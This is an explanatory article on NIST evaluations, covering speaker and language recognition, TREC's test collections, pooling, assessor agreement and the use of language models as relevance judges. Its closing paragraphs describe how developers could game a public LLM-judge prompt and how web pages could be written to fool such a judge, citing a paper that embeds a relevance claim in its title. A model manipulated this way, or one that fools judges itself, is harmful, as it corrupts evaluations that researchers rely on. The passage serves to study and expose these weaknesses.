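The 2024 round used speakers of Tunisian Arabic, French and English. NIST gave equal weight to each combination of gender, matching or different sources, and matching or different languages, so a system could not get a good score just by doing well on the most common kind of trial. The table shows actual costs for the Johns Hopkins and MIT team's main audio systems, after the team had improved their calibration:

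| Recordings compared | Standard training data | Additional training data |
|---|---|---|
| Same type of source | 0.439 | 0.269 |
| Telephone and video | 0.644 | 0.393 |
| Same language | 0.527 | 0.311 |
| Different languages | 0.556 | 0.350 |

Changing the source raised the cost by 46% to 47%, while changing the language raised it by 5% to 12%. More training data helped in every row but did not reduce the relative gap between sources. These figures come from one team, but *Analysis of the ABC Classification Backends for NIST SRE24* (Cumani, Silnova and colleagues, 2025) also reports that source mismatch was a problem and that calibrating separately for different conditions reduced its effect.

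Language may matter more in other settings. Farhadipour, Marquenie and colleagues (2026), in *TidyVoice 2026 Challenge Evaluation Plan*, say that a change of language significantly harms performance, and attribute this to the field's reliance on English data. NIST's 2024 test covered only three languages, and teams had development recordings in all of them, so its small language gap may not hold for languages that are rare in the data used to build a system.

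Video let systems identify people by face as well as by voice. Using only the standard audio training data, the Johns Hopkins and MIT team had a detection cost on the audio-visual trials of 0.654 from voices alone, 0.169 from faces alone and 0.101 from both. *The 2024 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation* (Greenberg, Diduch and colleagues, 2025) reports large gains from combining voices and faces across the 11 participating teams.

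The 2024 round was still the latest in 2026, when NIST (2026) planned a panel to collect researchers' views on future evaluations.

### Language recognition

Language recognition tests use the same method, but the target is a language instead of a person. The weights given to the two kinds of error can also differ. In one early example, Martin and colleagues weighted misses and false alarms equally for languages, but weighted misses 10 times as heavily as false alarms for speakers.

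NIST ran an exploratory language recognition test in 1996 but decided there was too little interest for frequent rounds. It lacked the data and organisation for another until 2003, when it planned to hold one every two years from then on. *The 1996 Language Recognition Evaluation Plan* (1996) already called for systems that could distinguish similar languages and dialects, and later rounds put more emphasis on this. NIST (2011) focused on telling pairs of languages apart, and the 2015 round grouped related languages together. Researchers also became more interested in recordings of under ten seconds, which give a system little speech to analyse.

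The 2022 test covered 14 languages, including Tunisian, Algerian and Libyan Arabic, as well as Xhosa and Zulu. It used telephone calls and broadcasts, and the *NIST 2022 Language Recognition Evaluation Plan* (Lee, Greenberg and colleagues, 2022) gave the two sources equal weight in the main score. The Linguistic Data Consortium's *2022 NIST Language Recognition Evaluation Test and Development Sets* (2026) includes about 222 hours of recordings and the answer keys.

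## TIPSTER and TREC: measuring text search

In the speaker and language tests, NIST knew the right answer to every trial in advance. Text search is harder to score, because nobody knows which documents in a large archive answer a question until someone has read them. Researchers found a way to handle this for small archives in the 1960s, but didn't make it work for large ones until the 1990s.

### The Cranfield experiments

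In the 1950s, librarians and information scientists disagreed fiercely about how to index documents. *On the history of evaluation in IR* (Robertson, 2008) describes the argument as mostly philosophical and the idea of running an experiment as radical. Cyril Cleverdon, the librarian of the College of Aeronautics at Cranfield in England, ran an experiment in which experts in four rival schemes indexed documents and then searched for answers to a set of questions.

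Cleverdon got the questions by asking authors what had prompted their work. A search succeeded if it found the author's own document. The four schemes' results did not differ greatly. The scheme that came last moved to first place when the team set up its card index differently, so practical details may have mattered more than the principles people had been arguing about.

Critics said that the questions were unrealistic and that finding one known document was a poor test. The method also did not measure precision, since a search could return many useless documents along with the right one and still succeed. In a second experiment, Cleverdon's team got questions the same way but removed the authors' own documents. A single judge per question then decided which of the other documents were relevant.

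The Cranfield collection was the first well-known *test collection*, which is a fixed set of documents, a set of questions and a record of which documents answer which question, known as *relevance judgments*. It had 1,400 documents and 225 questions. The main finding shocked many people at the time. Searches worked best when they used combinations of ordinary words, almost exactly as they appeared in the text.

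### Why small collections convinced few people

Once a test collection exists, anyone can score a new search method on it without judging the documents again. Karen Spärck Jones of Cambridge University was one of the first to see how useful this was. She also found its limits when some of her results on grouping related words held for the Cranfield documents but not for other collections.

Later collections were larger, but still far smaller than the archives companies were searching by 1990. Voorhees (2007), in *TREC*, says that the operators of commercial search systems doubted that methods tested on so few documents would work on their archives. They had good reason, since ruling out 99% of the documents leaves 14 to read in the Cranfield collection but 10,000 in a collection of a million.

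Small collections could also make good ideas look ineffective. Harman writes in *Overview of the First Text Retrieval Conference (TREC-1)* that searching for phrases seemed an obvious improvement but had repeatedly failed to raise scores, and that larger collections might show a benefit. Research groups rarely used the same data and measures, so their results were hard to compare or combine.

Spärck Jones designed a much larger "ideal" collection in the 1970s, but British research funding was too scarce to build it. In 1991 Robertson and a colleague wrote a paper arguing that the field was moving away from test collections. Before the paper came out, NIST announced TREC, which Robertson describes as the "ideal" collection on a grander scale, with US funding.

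### What TIPSTER wanted

In 1991 DARPA asked NIST to build a large test collection for TIPSTER, its new text programme. NIST also offered to hold a workshop, which became TREC. NIST's *A Brief History of TREC* credits Donna Harman of NIST and Charles Wayne, the DARPA manager who had promoted the same kind of testing for speech, with starting TREC. Four contractors worked intensively on search for TIPSTER, while TREC let groups without DARPA money try the same tasks.

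The imagined user was an intelligence analyst, who would read many documents and keep revising a query to avoid missing anything important. There were two tasks because analysts search in two ways. The *ad hoc* task used new questions on a fixed set of documents, as when someone looks up a subject in a library. The *routing* task applied standing questions to new documents, as when someone follows a subject in the daily news.

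Harman's team filled two CD-ROMs with about a gigabyte of text each. The 742,611 documents included articles from the *Wall Street Journal*, the Associated Press and computer magazines, notices from the *Federal Register* and abstracts from the Department of Energy. The collection had about 530 times as many documents as Cranfield's, and their lengths varied much more, from abstracts of under 100 words to government notices of many thousands. NIST left most of the errors in the text because real archives have errors too.

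Teams had to send NIST their routing queries before receiving the test documents. In the ad hoc task, they could adapt their systems to the documents but not to the test questions, and what a system learned from one question was not allowed to affect how it handled the next.

### The form of a topic

TREC distinguishes between a *topic*, which describes what a person wants to know, and a *query*, which is what the search system receives. Teams could turn topics into queries by hand or by program. The first TREC had 50 topics for the ad hoc task and another 50 for routing. Topic 066 looked roughly like this:

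| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Domain | Science and technology |
| Title | Natural language processing |
| Description | Find a type of language technology that someone in the US is developing or selling |
| Narrative | A relevant document must name the company or institution, identify the technology and give at least one feature of the product |
| Concepts | Related terms, such as "translation", "dictionary" and "software applications" |
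| Factors | Nationality: US |

The narrative was mainly for the people judging the documents, and it could be strict. Topic 121 asked for obituaries of prominent Americans who had died of a named type of cancer, and a notice of one or two lines did not count. Strictness affected the systems' results less than expected, and they did as well on topics with very restrictive narratives as on more open ones.

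Harman describes those judges, whom NIST calls assessors, as "retired analysts" in *Document Detection Data Preparation*. Robertson adds that they had worked for one of the security agencies. Other people who used search systems wrote the early topics. They tried each idea on a sample of the documents and kept the ideas that found roughly 25 to 100 matches. From the third TREC on, the assessors wrote topics about things they wanted to know and judged the results themselves, which made it much clearer what each topic's writer had meant.

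### Pooling, step by step

Judging every document for all 100 topics would have taken more than 74 million decisions. Harman instead used *pooling*, which Spärck Jones and Keith van Rijsbergen had recommended in 1975:

1. Each team submits a run that ranks the best documents for every topic. The first TREC accepted up to 200 per topic.
2. For each topic, NIST takes the top 100 documents from each run.
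3. NIST merges these lists, removes duplicates and sorts the remaining documents by number, so their order no longer shows how highly any system ranked them.
4. One assessor reads all the documents in the pool and marks each as relevant or not.
5. NIST scores every run against these judgments and treats all documents outside the pool as not relevant.

Here is a smaller example, with three runs and a pool made from the top two documents of each:

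| Run | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Document 14 | Document 90 | Document 25 |
| B | Document 90 | Document 71 | Document 14 |
| C | Document 38 | Document 90 | Document 52 |

The pool contains documents 14, 38, 71 and 90. Run A put document 14 in the pool, so run B gets credit for it if it is relevant, even though B ranked it third. Documents 25 and 52 are outside the pool, so they count as not relevant even if they answer the topic.

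In the first TREC, 33 ad hoc runs could have put 3,300 different documents into each topic's pool. The average pool had 1,279, of which 277 were relevant. A random sample of the same size would have contained about one relevant document for every two topics, because only about one document in 2,700 was known to be relevant to a given topic.

Pooling also means that the answer key depends partly on what the competing systems retrieve. This puts later systems at a disadvantage, as in TRECVID's video searches. The next section covers how much this distorts the scores.

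### Average precision

Precision and recall ignore the order of the results, but a searcher would rather see the relevant documents first. *Average precision* takes the order into account. Each time a relevant document appears in the ranking, the scorer calculates the precision up to that point. The scorer then adds up these values and divides by the total number of relevant documents, including any the system missed.

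Suppose a topic has four relevant documents, and a system puts three of them at ranks 1, 3 and 6 but misses the fourth:

| Relevant document | Rank | Precision at that rank |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1/1 |
| Second | 3 | 2/3 |
| Third | 6 | 3/6 |
| Fourth | Not found | 0 |

Average precision = (1 + 2/3 + 3/6 + 0) / 4 = 0.54

Another system might find the same three documents at ranks 4, 5 and 6. Over the first six results, both systems have a precision of 50% and a recall of 75%. But the second system's average precision is only (1/4 + 2/5 + 3/6 + 0) / 4 = 0.29, because its first three results are irrelevant.

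A perfect ranking scores 1 on any topic, however many relevant documents there are. This is an advantage over precision in the first ten results, which can't exceed 30% if only three relevant documents exist. To score a whole run, TREC takes the mean over all topics, so a topic with 10 relevant documents counts as much as one with 500.

The first TREC compared runs by a related measure, the average of precision at 11 levels of recall from 0% to 100%. Teams could submit only 200 documents per topic, which was a problem for this measure because many topics had more relevant documents than that. One TIPSTER system scored 0.42 on its full ranking but 0.33 when NIST counted everything after the first 200 as not relevant. By the fourth TREC, teams were submitting 1,000 documents per topic.

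### What the first rounds found

Twenty-five systems took part in the first TREC in 1992. Most teams spent their time getting their software to handle so much text and had little left for tuning. Harman therefore treated the scores as a baseline and warned against declaring any method better or worse.

In the ad hoc task, queries that programs built from the topics did as well as queries that people wrote, and in the routing task the programs' queries did clearly better. The three best automatic ad hoc runs all used SMART, a search system that Gerard Salton's group at Cornell University had been developing since the 1960s. SMART gives a word more weight if it appears often in a document, and less if it appears in many documents. It then ranks documents by how well their weighted words match the query.

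The organisers made the task harder to compare from year to year by changing the topics. The figures below come from Harman, in *Overview of the Fourth Text REtrieval Conference (TREC-4)*, and cover only the main ad hoc runs:

| Round | Average words in a topic | Documents judged per topic | Relevant documents per topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC-1 (1992) | 149 | 1,279 | 277 |
| TREC-2 (1993) | 178 | 1,106 | 210 |
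| TREC-3 (1994) | 119 | 1,005 | 146 |
| TREC-4 (1995) | 16 | 1,345 | 115 |

NIST chose narrower topics each year, because assessors were more likely to find all the relevant documents if there were fewer of them. It also cut the topics to 16 words after complaints that they were much longer than what real users type.

Systems improved significantly at TREC-2, and at TREC-3 several teams had success with *query expansion*. In this method, the system runs a first search, assumes that the top documents are relevant and adds words from them to the query. Cornell's version added 500 words from 30 documents. This helps when the first search goes well, but if the top documents are about the wrong subject, the extra words make the query worse.

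TREC-4 had 36 participating systems, and its short topics lowered the scores of almost all of them. Among teams that had done well the year before, scores fell by 14% at Cornell, 34% at the University of Massachusetts and 36% at City University in London. The Massachusetts team had improved its software, and its new formula scored almost 5% better than its old one on the TREC-4 topics. Anyone comparing only the yearly scores would have concluded that the system had got much worse.

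Cornell's group found a better way to measure progress. It kept an unchanged copy of the SMART system it had used at each of the first eight TRECs, then ran all eight versions on all eight test collections. On every collection, the later versions did much better than the earlier ones, and the latest scored about twice as high as the earliest. Developers of the later versions could learn from the older collections, but this can't explain the gain on the newest one, which wasn't used to develop any of the versions.

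The experiment covered only SMART, but Voorhees argues that its results consistently moved with those of other systems, so the doubling probably holds for the field.

Some of the improvement came from teams borrowing from each other. City University's Okapi system used a formula that worked well for words that appear many times in a long document. For TREC-4, the Massachusetts team combined this formula with its own, and a team at RMIT University in Australia combined it with an older measure. A version of the Okapi formula called BM25 was still in use at TREC in 2026.

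### From one task to many tracks

TREC-4 added five formal tracks to the two main tasks. Teams could search a Mexican newspaper in Spanish, merge results from several databases, filter a stream of documents, study how people search interactively, or search text in which NIST had randomly damaged 10% or 20% of the characters. The damaged-text runs added an average of 205 documents to each pool to be judged, and none were relevant. The interactive runs added 84, of which 13 were relevant, so people working with a search system found relevant documents that the automatic runs had missed.

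Specialised tracks gradually replaced the original tasks. Routing ended in 1997 and the ad hoc task in 1999, after eight rounds. By then many teams were more interested in new kinds of search, as the participation figures in Soboroff and Awad (2026), in *The 34th Text REtrieval Conference*, show:

| Track | Started | Groups in first round | Most groups in any round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 1999 | 17 | 30 |
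| Question answering | 1999 | 20 | 36 |
| Legal search | 2006 | 6 | 17 |

The web brought far larger collections, and a pool of ordinary size covers only a tiny part of them. A related track from 2004 to 2006 looked for practical ways to judge results on collections this large. In question answering, systems had to return the answer itself instead of a list of documents. The methods for marking complex answers later became the basis for marking text written by language models. The legal track covered the searches lawyers do before a trial, when missing a document can have serious consequences. In 2020, TREC-COVID tested searches of research papers about the pandemic, in several rounds so that the collection could grow along with the literature.

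CENTRE, a new track that asked teams to reproduce earlier results, attracted only one group. Total participation rose to 121 groups in 2011, when 58 of them entered a new track on searching microblogs. It fell to 46 in 2023 and then recovered.

### TREC in 2025 and 2026

The 2025 TREC meeting took place online on 11 and 12 December, after what Soboroff and Awad call an "uncertain and challenging calendar". Seventy-three groups from 23 countries took part in ten tracks. In one track, systems had to identify a film, book or place from someone's vague and partly wrong memory of it. In another, they had to predict which language model would answer a question best. For that track, NIST's assessors kept rewriting each question until three current models all failed to answer it satisfactorily.

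The most popular track, with 23 groups, was on *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG). A RAG system searches for documents and then uses a language model to write an answer based on them. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams received 105 requests of several sentences each. Their systems had to write answers of up to 400 words and link sentences to the documents that supported them. A sentence with no citation counted as unsupported.

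The requests were less realistic than the assessors' own questions at TREC-3. The organisers had a program combine each group of related search queries into one longer request, because writing requests by hand was too much work. One request covered athletes' pay, inclusion, culture, business, equipment and training, which few people would ask for in a single search.

NIST's assessors marked answers to 22 of the requests by hand. They drew up lists of facts that a good answer needed and checked which ones each answer contained. The best system fully covered 39% of the essential facts on average. Answers could be no longer than 400 words, so systems may have omitted some facts for lack of space rather than because they failed to find them.

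For 2026 the organisers raised the limit to 1,024 words and moved to a collection of about 553 million documents, some 745 times as many as in 1992. Irankhah, Ramachandran and colleagues (2026), in *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG*, set out the other rules:

- Systems answered 119 requests and had to find their own evidence. In 2025, teams could use documents that the organisers had already selected.
- Each sentence could have up to three citations, with the strongest first.
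- A sentence without a citation scored zero on the measure of how well citations supported the answer as a whole.
- In the search task, systems had to decide how many documents to return for each request, and to return all the useful ones and no others.

The last rule reverses a disadvantage from 1992, when the scoring badly penalised some systems for stopping once they ran out of good matches, sometimes after only ten documents. In 2026 deciding when to stop was part of the task, and it was hard. The system built by Irankhah and colleagues at Yale returned an average of 57.5 documents, with 45.5% precision and 11.8% recall.

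The Yale team used a language model to remove citations that did not support the sentences they were attached to, which raised precision in the team's own tests. The removals also left 24% of the sentences in the submitted answers without a citation, and those sentences scored zero under the citation rule. Rewriting or deleting an unsupported sentence would usually serve the reader better than removing only its citation.

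Another team used the test requests in a way that the 1992 rules would have forbidden. *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (Zendel, Ran and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team ran AI agents on all 119 requests, recorded which passages the agents kept, and used the choices for 95 of the requests to train its search software. The team had no access to the official judgments and disclosed what it did. But because the software was trained on most of the test requests, its results are weaker evidence of how it would handle new ones.

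The other 2026 tracks cover both old and new problems. Change Detection, which is close to the routing task of 1992, models an expert who follows a subject over time and wants the most important new information at the top of a reading queue. In RAGTIME, systems write reports based on news in English, Russian, Chinese and Spanish. User Simulation tests whether programs can replace human searchers in experiments.

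TREC has lost one of its main advantages in evaluating systems that write answers. Once assessors have judged a document, the judgment applies to every later system that finds it, but a new system writes new sentences that nobody has judged. Soboroff and Awad say that current methods therefore take a lot of labour and don't produce reusable test collections.

AutoJudge, the third new track of 2026, is an attempt to get around this. Participants received anonymised runs from other tracks and had until 30 September to submit programs that judge them automatically. TREC Auto-Judge planned to compare the programs' results with the human assessments after the November conference.

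## Whether relevance judgments can be trusted

TREC's scores depend on two shortcuts. One person decides which documents are relevant to a topic, and nobody reads the documents outside the pool. Critics objected to both long before language models were used to search or to judge relevance. Their objections were testable because NIST had kept earlier runs and could rescore them with different judgments.

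### When assessors disagree

Two people who read the same article often disagree about whether it is relevant to a question, and the same person may judge it differently on another day. If a system's rank depended on who judged its results, the rankings would be nearly worthless.

Voorhees (2000), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, tested whether relevance judgments can be trusted and did so by rescoring TREC runs with different people's judgments. For the main experiment, which used TREC-4 topics, NIST had two people besides the original assessor judge each topic, drawing on 14 assessors in all. The new assessors read up to 200 documents per topic that the original assessor had marked relevant and 200 that the original assessor had rejected.

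The study measured agreement by overlap:

overlap = documents both people marked relevant ÷ documents at least one of them marked relevant

For pairs of TREC-4 assessors, the overlap in relevance judgments was between 0.42 and 0.49. Overlap is the number of documents both assessors marked relevant divided by the number that at least one of them did. If each marked 100 documents and 60 were on both lists, the overlap would be 60/140, or 0.43. At the TREC-4 level, a system that returned exactly the documents one assessor marked relevant would have a precision and recall of only about 60% to 65% by the other's judgments, if their lists were equally long.

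With three sets of judgments for each of 48 topics, there are 3⁴⁸ ways to put together an answer key. Voorhees ranked the runs by many of these and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau:

tau = (pairs of runs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings agree, from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. Ten runs make 45 pairs, so swapping two neighbours gives a tau of (44 − 1)/45, or 0.96. According to NIST, the average tau between rankings based on different sets of relevance judgments was 0.938, so about 3% of pairs were ranked in the opposite order. The result was similar with other topics, other measures and judgments made by groups.

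The scores did change with the assessor, so Voorhees warns in *Philosophy of IR Evaluation* that an absolute score means little and only comparisons on the same collection are valid. A strict assessor lowers nearly every system's score, and most other differences between assessors cancel out over 48 topics.

This works only if the assessors are competent. Peter Bailey and colleagues later compared three kinds of judges for a TREC track on searching an organisation's documents. Two groups of subject experts produced similar rankings of the runs. Judges from the participating teams, who lacked that expertise, produced different rankings from the most expert group.

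Many newer collections also give assessors no narrative explaining what counts as relevant, and they use four grades instead of a yes or no. *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment on one of these collections, from TREC's 2019 Deep Learning track. Eight search researchers rejudged its 43 topics, with two judging each topic.

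One query was "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy" (dysarthria is a speech disorder). One judge imagined a reader whose sibling had cerebral palsy and who wanted to know what to expect. The other judge rejected almost every passage, having imagined a reader who knew the medical terms and needed only the connection between them. Across the topics, the overlap between the original assessors and the new ones was only 0.11 to 0.19 on four grades, but 0.45 to 0.48 when the researchers reduced the grades to relevant or not relevant. The system rankings were still similar, with a tau of 0.88 to 0.90.

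### Relevant documents that nobody judged

Pooling treats every unread document as not relevant, though some are relevant. When NIST judged documents at ranks 101 to 200 from some early runs, it found 11% more relevant documents for TREC-2 and 21% more for TREC-3.

Missing documents do little harm if every system loses about equally. But a new system can lose much more than the systems that supplied the pool. Suppose a topic has four known relevant pages. A new system puts a relevant but unjudged page at rank 1 and three of the known pages at ranks 2 to 4. An older system, whose results were in the pool, puts the same three known pages at ranks 1 to 3 and finds nothing else. Their average precision would be:

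| | With the page unjudged | With the page judged relevant |
|---|---|---|
| New system | (1/2 + 2/3 + 3/4 + 0) / 4 = 0.48 | (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0) / 5 = 0.80 |
| Older system | (1 + 1 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 0.75 | (1 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 5 = 0.60 |

The new system is better, but the incomplete judgments put it well behind.

In 1998 the Australian computer scientist Justin Zobel found a way to estimate how often this happened. For each run, he deleted the relevant documents that it alone had put in the pool, then scored it again. This gave the run the score it would have received if it had arrived after the judging. Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues (2007) report in *Bias and the limits of pooling for large collections* that scores changed by an average of 2.2% on the TREC-3 collection and 0.5% on TREC-5.

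Zobel also concluded that pooling missed many relevant documents, especially for topics with a lot of them. The recall figures were therefore too high, but the comparisons between systems were mostly sound. Voorhees concludes more generally that a small, fair set of judgments is better than a larger, biased one.

NIST later made the test harder by deleting every document that only one research group had found, since a group's runs tend to resemble each other. Scores changed by an average of 0.8% for TREC-8, but by 6.3% and 8.0% for two collections used to test searching across languages. Buckley and colleagues advise caution with those two collections when a system returns many unjudged documents near the top.

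### How large collections favour obvious matches

Zobel's test can miss a bias that all the runs share. If they all find the same kind of document and miss the same kind, deleting one run's contribution changes little, and the collection looks fair. An unusual run exposed this problem in 2005.

That year TREC reused 50 difficult old topics on AQUAINT, a new collection of about a million news stories. Chris Buckley of Sabir Research built queries from the documents that assessors had marked relevant to the same topics in an older collection. His program took the 250 words that occurred most often in those documents and adjusted their weights. Most other systems relied much more on the words in the topic's title.

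Buckley's run had a mediocre mean average precision of 0.266, but it added 2,750 documents to the pool. About 405 of them were relevant documents that none of the other 49 runs had contributed. Without those documents in the answer key, the run would have scored 0.202.

Buckley and colleagues traced the problem to the size of the collection. Search systems sensibly rank documents containing words from the topic's title first. These documents soon run out in a small collection, leaving room in the pool for relevant documents that use other words, but in a large collection they can fill the whole pool. For AQUAINT, NIST judged only the top 55 documents from each run, and at that depth the systems were still returning mostly title-word matches.

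| Collection | Documents | Share of relevant documents containing an average title word | Share of judged documents that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older collection, same topics as AQUAINT | 528,155 | 59% | 5.5% |
| AQUAINT | 1,033,461 | 72% | 17.4% |
| TREC-8 small web | 250,000 | 85% | 4.8% |
| Terabyte track, 2004 | 25 million | 89% | 18.3% |
| Terabyte track, 2005 | 25 million | 90% | 23.0% |

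The first two rows are the best evidence because they share the same 50 topics, and the title-word share rose for 48 of them. A high share alone proves little. The small web collection had one, but NIST found less than one new relevant document per topic when it searched that collection for missed documents using Buckley's method. The Terabyte collections are more worrying because assessors also marked about a fifth of the judged documents relevant, so there were probably many more relevant documents below the cutoff.

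Judging deeper would help, but getting past the title-word matches in 25 million pages would take far more reading than NIST could pay for. Assessors could instead keep reading from one run while it yields relevant documents and switch to others when it stops. In a simulation, this method found 79% of the known relevant documents while requiring assessors to read only 48% of the non-relevant ones. That reduction still wasn't enough for the largest collections. In 2006 NIST also tried judging a random sample of deeper documents, and systems ranked somewhat differently on the sample than on the pool. By 2007 Voorhees accepted that pooling could not produce reusable collections of unlimited size.

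### Old collections and neural search

Neural search systems learn from examples which texts answer which queries, so they can match a query to a document that uses different words. Large pools tend to miss such documents. Yilmaz, Craswell and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *On the Reliability of Test Collections for Evaluating Systems of Different Types* that most test collections were older than these systems and had no neural runs in their pools. A better system might therefore get a worse score because the relevant documents it found were missing from the pool.

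Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin (2022), in *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?*, tested this on TREC-8, a collection from 1999. They ran three neural systems and two versions of BM25, the word-matching formula. They pooled the top 50 documents from these five runs with those from 52 old runs that had not contributed to the original pools. This produced 3,842 documents that nobody had judged, and NIST's assessors found only 158 relevant.

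Adding the new judgments hardly changed the ranking of the 134 runs. Tau was 0.993 for mean average precision and 0.999 for precision in the first ten results. On one topic, however, four documents newly judged relevant moved a neural run up 53 places while raising its average precision only from 0.002 to 0.019. Most automatic systems scored so low on this topic that tiny differences separated them.

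The neural systems in this experiment were not very good. The researchers had trained them on other data and had not tuned them for TREC-8. Two of the three scored below plain BM25, and the best came 52nd. A stronger system might find more unjudged relevant documents. Voorhees and colleagues think serious distortion is still unlikely, because a system would have to find many of these documents and rank them above most of the known relevant ones, on many topics.

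TREC-8 was also an unusually thorough collection. Assessors had made 86,830 judgments for only 50 topics, and the pools included runs in which people had searched by hand. Of the 4,728 relevant documents, those people found 1,131 that no automatic run had contributed. The new runs recovered fewer than 100 of those 1,131. The experiment is good evidence for TREC-8 and collections built like it, but not for huge collections with shallow pools. Parry and colleagues note that NIST discourages use of the 2021 Deep Learning collection because its much larger set of documents led to pool bias.

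Parry and colleagues also found that researchers have used the 2019 Deep Learning collection so often that their systems may have adapted to the opinions of its original assessors, a problem that more judging would not fix. When the new judges' opinions replaced the original ones, several systems based on large language models, or trained to imitate them, fell in the rankings. Older word-matching systems mostly kept their places.

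The researchers turned the new judges' grades into rankings and scored them as a search system's output would be, to see how much room for improvement was left. They used nDCG@10, which gives more credit for placing higher-graded results earlier in the top ten and has a maximum of 1. The human rankings scored up to 0.81, and the best search systems scored 0.78 to 0.80. A system that scored 0.90 would probably be better at predicting the original assessors' preferences than at serving other people. The researchers suggest that such collections need an expiry date.

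### How many topics are enough

A test with too few topics would be unreliable even if its judgments were fair and complete. A search system can do very well on one topic and fail on the next, so its average score depends on which topics the organisers chose.

Three runs from TREC-8 had mean average precision scores of 0.281, 0.324 and 0.373 over the same 50 topics. The 0.043 gap between the first two was statistically significant. The 0.049 gap between the last two was larger but not significant in an ordinary two-sided test, because it varied much more from topic to topic. On 10 of the 50 topics, the run with the higher average was notably worse.

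The arithmetic is the same as in the matched-pairs test for speech, with topics in place of speech segments, so the uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of topics. If the differences between two systems have a standard deviation of 0.15, the smallest average difference that would be significant at the 5% level is:

| Topics | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|
| 25 | 0.059 |
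| 50 | 0.042 |
| 100 | 0.029 |
| 200 | 0.021 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many topics, which helps explain why advice on the number of topics has varied so much. *A few good topics* quotes Spärck Jones and van Rijsbergen's 1976 view that fewer than 75 topics were of little use and 250 were usually acceptable. Later researchers recommended at least 25 and preferably 50, and a 2008 analysis of statistical power recommended 150.

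In *The Effect of Topic Set Size on Retrieval Experiment Error*, Voorhees and Buckley used TREC results to estimate how often a comparison of two systems would be wrong, given the number of topics and the difference between their scores. With 50 topics, the systems had to differ by 0.05 to 0.06 in mean average precision before a researcher could be 95% confident of getting the same order on another 50.

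TREC's usual 50 topics are enough to separate a very good system from an average one. In TREC-8 the best automatic run scored 0.330 and the median run 0.260. But 50 topics can't reliably rank systems with similar scores, so small improvements reported on a single collection are doubtful.

### Language models as assessors

More topics and deeper pools both require more judgments, so organisers became interested in having language models make them. Microsoft's Bing search engine has used language models alongside expert human judges for most of its internal measurements since late 2022. Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues (2024) built UMBRELA, an open-source version of Bing's method.

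The program gives a language model one query and one passage at a time. The instructions define four grades, from 0 for a passage unrelated to the query to 3 for one devoted to it that contains at least part of an answer. They tell the model to consider what the searcher probably wants, how well the passage matches that and how trustworthy the passage is, and then to return a single number. The model sees no examples of graded passages.

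Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024), in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, tried this during a real TREC round, the 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation. Teams submitted 77 runs for 301 queries, which the organisers had taken from recent Bing logs so that no judgments of them could be in the model's training data. The organisers compared four ways of judging the pools:

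- NIST's assessors judged everything, as in earlier years (27 topics).
- The model, GPT-4o, removed passages it graded 0, and assessors judged the rest without seeing its grades (29 topics).
- The model removed the same kind of passages, and assessors corrected its grades for the rest (30 topics).
- The model judged everything alone (all 301 topics).

The model was more generous than the assessors. On the 27 topics that both judged in full, an average pool of 332 passages divided up like this:

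| Grade | Assessors | Model |
|---|---|---|
| 0, not relevant | 172 | 108 |
| 1, related | 73 | 115 |
| 2, highly relevant | 57 | 77 |
| 3, perfectly relevant | 27 | 33 |

The system rankings were nevertheless similar, and the study concludes that the model's judgments can replace human ones for comparing whole runs. Using the model as a filter cut the assessors' reading by about 40%. Combining human and model judgments did not bring the rankings closer to the fully human ones, but each combination covered different topics, so this comparison is less direct.

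*LLMs as Assessors* (2026) puts the reported tau values for such comparisons at 0.8 and higher. At a tau of 0.8, 10% of pairs of runs change places, compared with about 3% when Voorhees replaced one human assessor with another. The two figures come from different collections and measures, but they suggest that replacing a person with a model can change the ranking of runs more than replacing one person with another.

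A high tau can also hide mistakes among the top runs, where they matter most. With 77 runs there are 2,926 pairs, most of them easy to order. If a judge reversed the top ten runs and kept the other 67 in place, tau would still be 0.97. This weakness also applies to studies of human assessors. According to *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026), the 2024 study found lower correlations when it compared systems on individual topics.

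Later results were mixed. In the 2025 track, five groups submitted 36 runs of automatic relevance judgments. Upadhyay and colleagues report that the best runs had agreement fractions with the human assessors of only 0.30 to 0.34. *NormasTCU* (2026), which tested models on specialised documents in Brazilian Portuguese, again found the models too generous. Their judgments were good enough to rank systems by measures that depend on the order of the results, such as nDCG@10, but not by precision or recall in the first ten. One likely reason is that precision gives a borderline document at rank 10 as much credit as an excellent one at rank 1.

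### The dispute over automatic judgments

The main arguments for using language models as judges are cost and coverage. In 2024, NIST's assessors fully judged about 9,000 passages for 27 topics, while the model judged about 108,000 for 301. By the square-root rule, increasing the number of topics from 27 to 301 cuts the uncertainty from the choice of topics by about 70%. A model could also judge new documents that later systems find, which would fill the gaps that Zobel and Buckley studied.

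But more topics reduce only random error. If the model is consistently biased toward a certain kind of wrong answer, the bias will affect all 301 topics, and the result will look more certain without being more accurate.

That preference is especially harmful when the systems under test contain the same model as the judge. Suppose passages A, B, C and E answer a query. The judge wrongly accepts D and rejects E. A search system using the same model returns A, B, C and D, while a better one returns A, B, C and E:

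| | Average precision by the model's judgments | Average precision by correct judgments |
|---|---|---|
| System using the same model | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Better system | 0.75 | 1.00 |

No system can score higher than one that reproduces the judge's opinions, so the test stops measuring progress once systems are as good as the judge. Developers could exploit this by grading their own results with UMBRELA's instructions, which are public, and submitting only the passages that score 3.

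Website owners could target the judge as well, by writing pages that it will rate as relevant. The title of a 2024 paper by Alaofi, Thomas and colleagues on how models can be fooled demonstrates the idea by ending with "Best Café near Me; This Paper Is Perfectly Relevant". Paul Thomas had also led the research that made Bing's method public.

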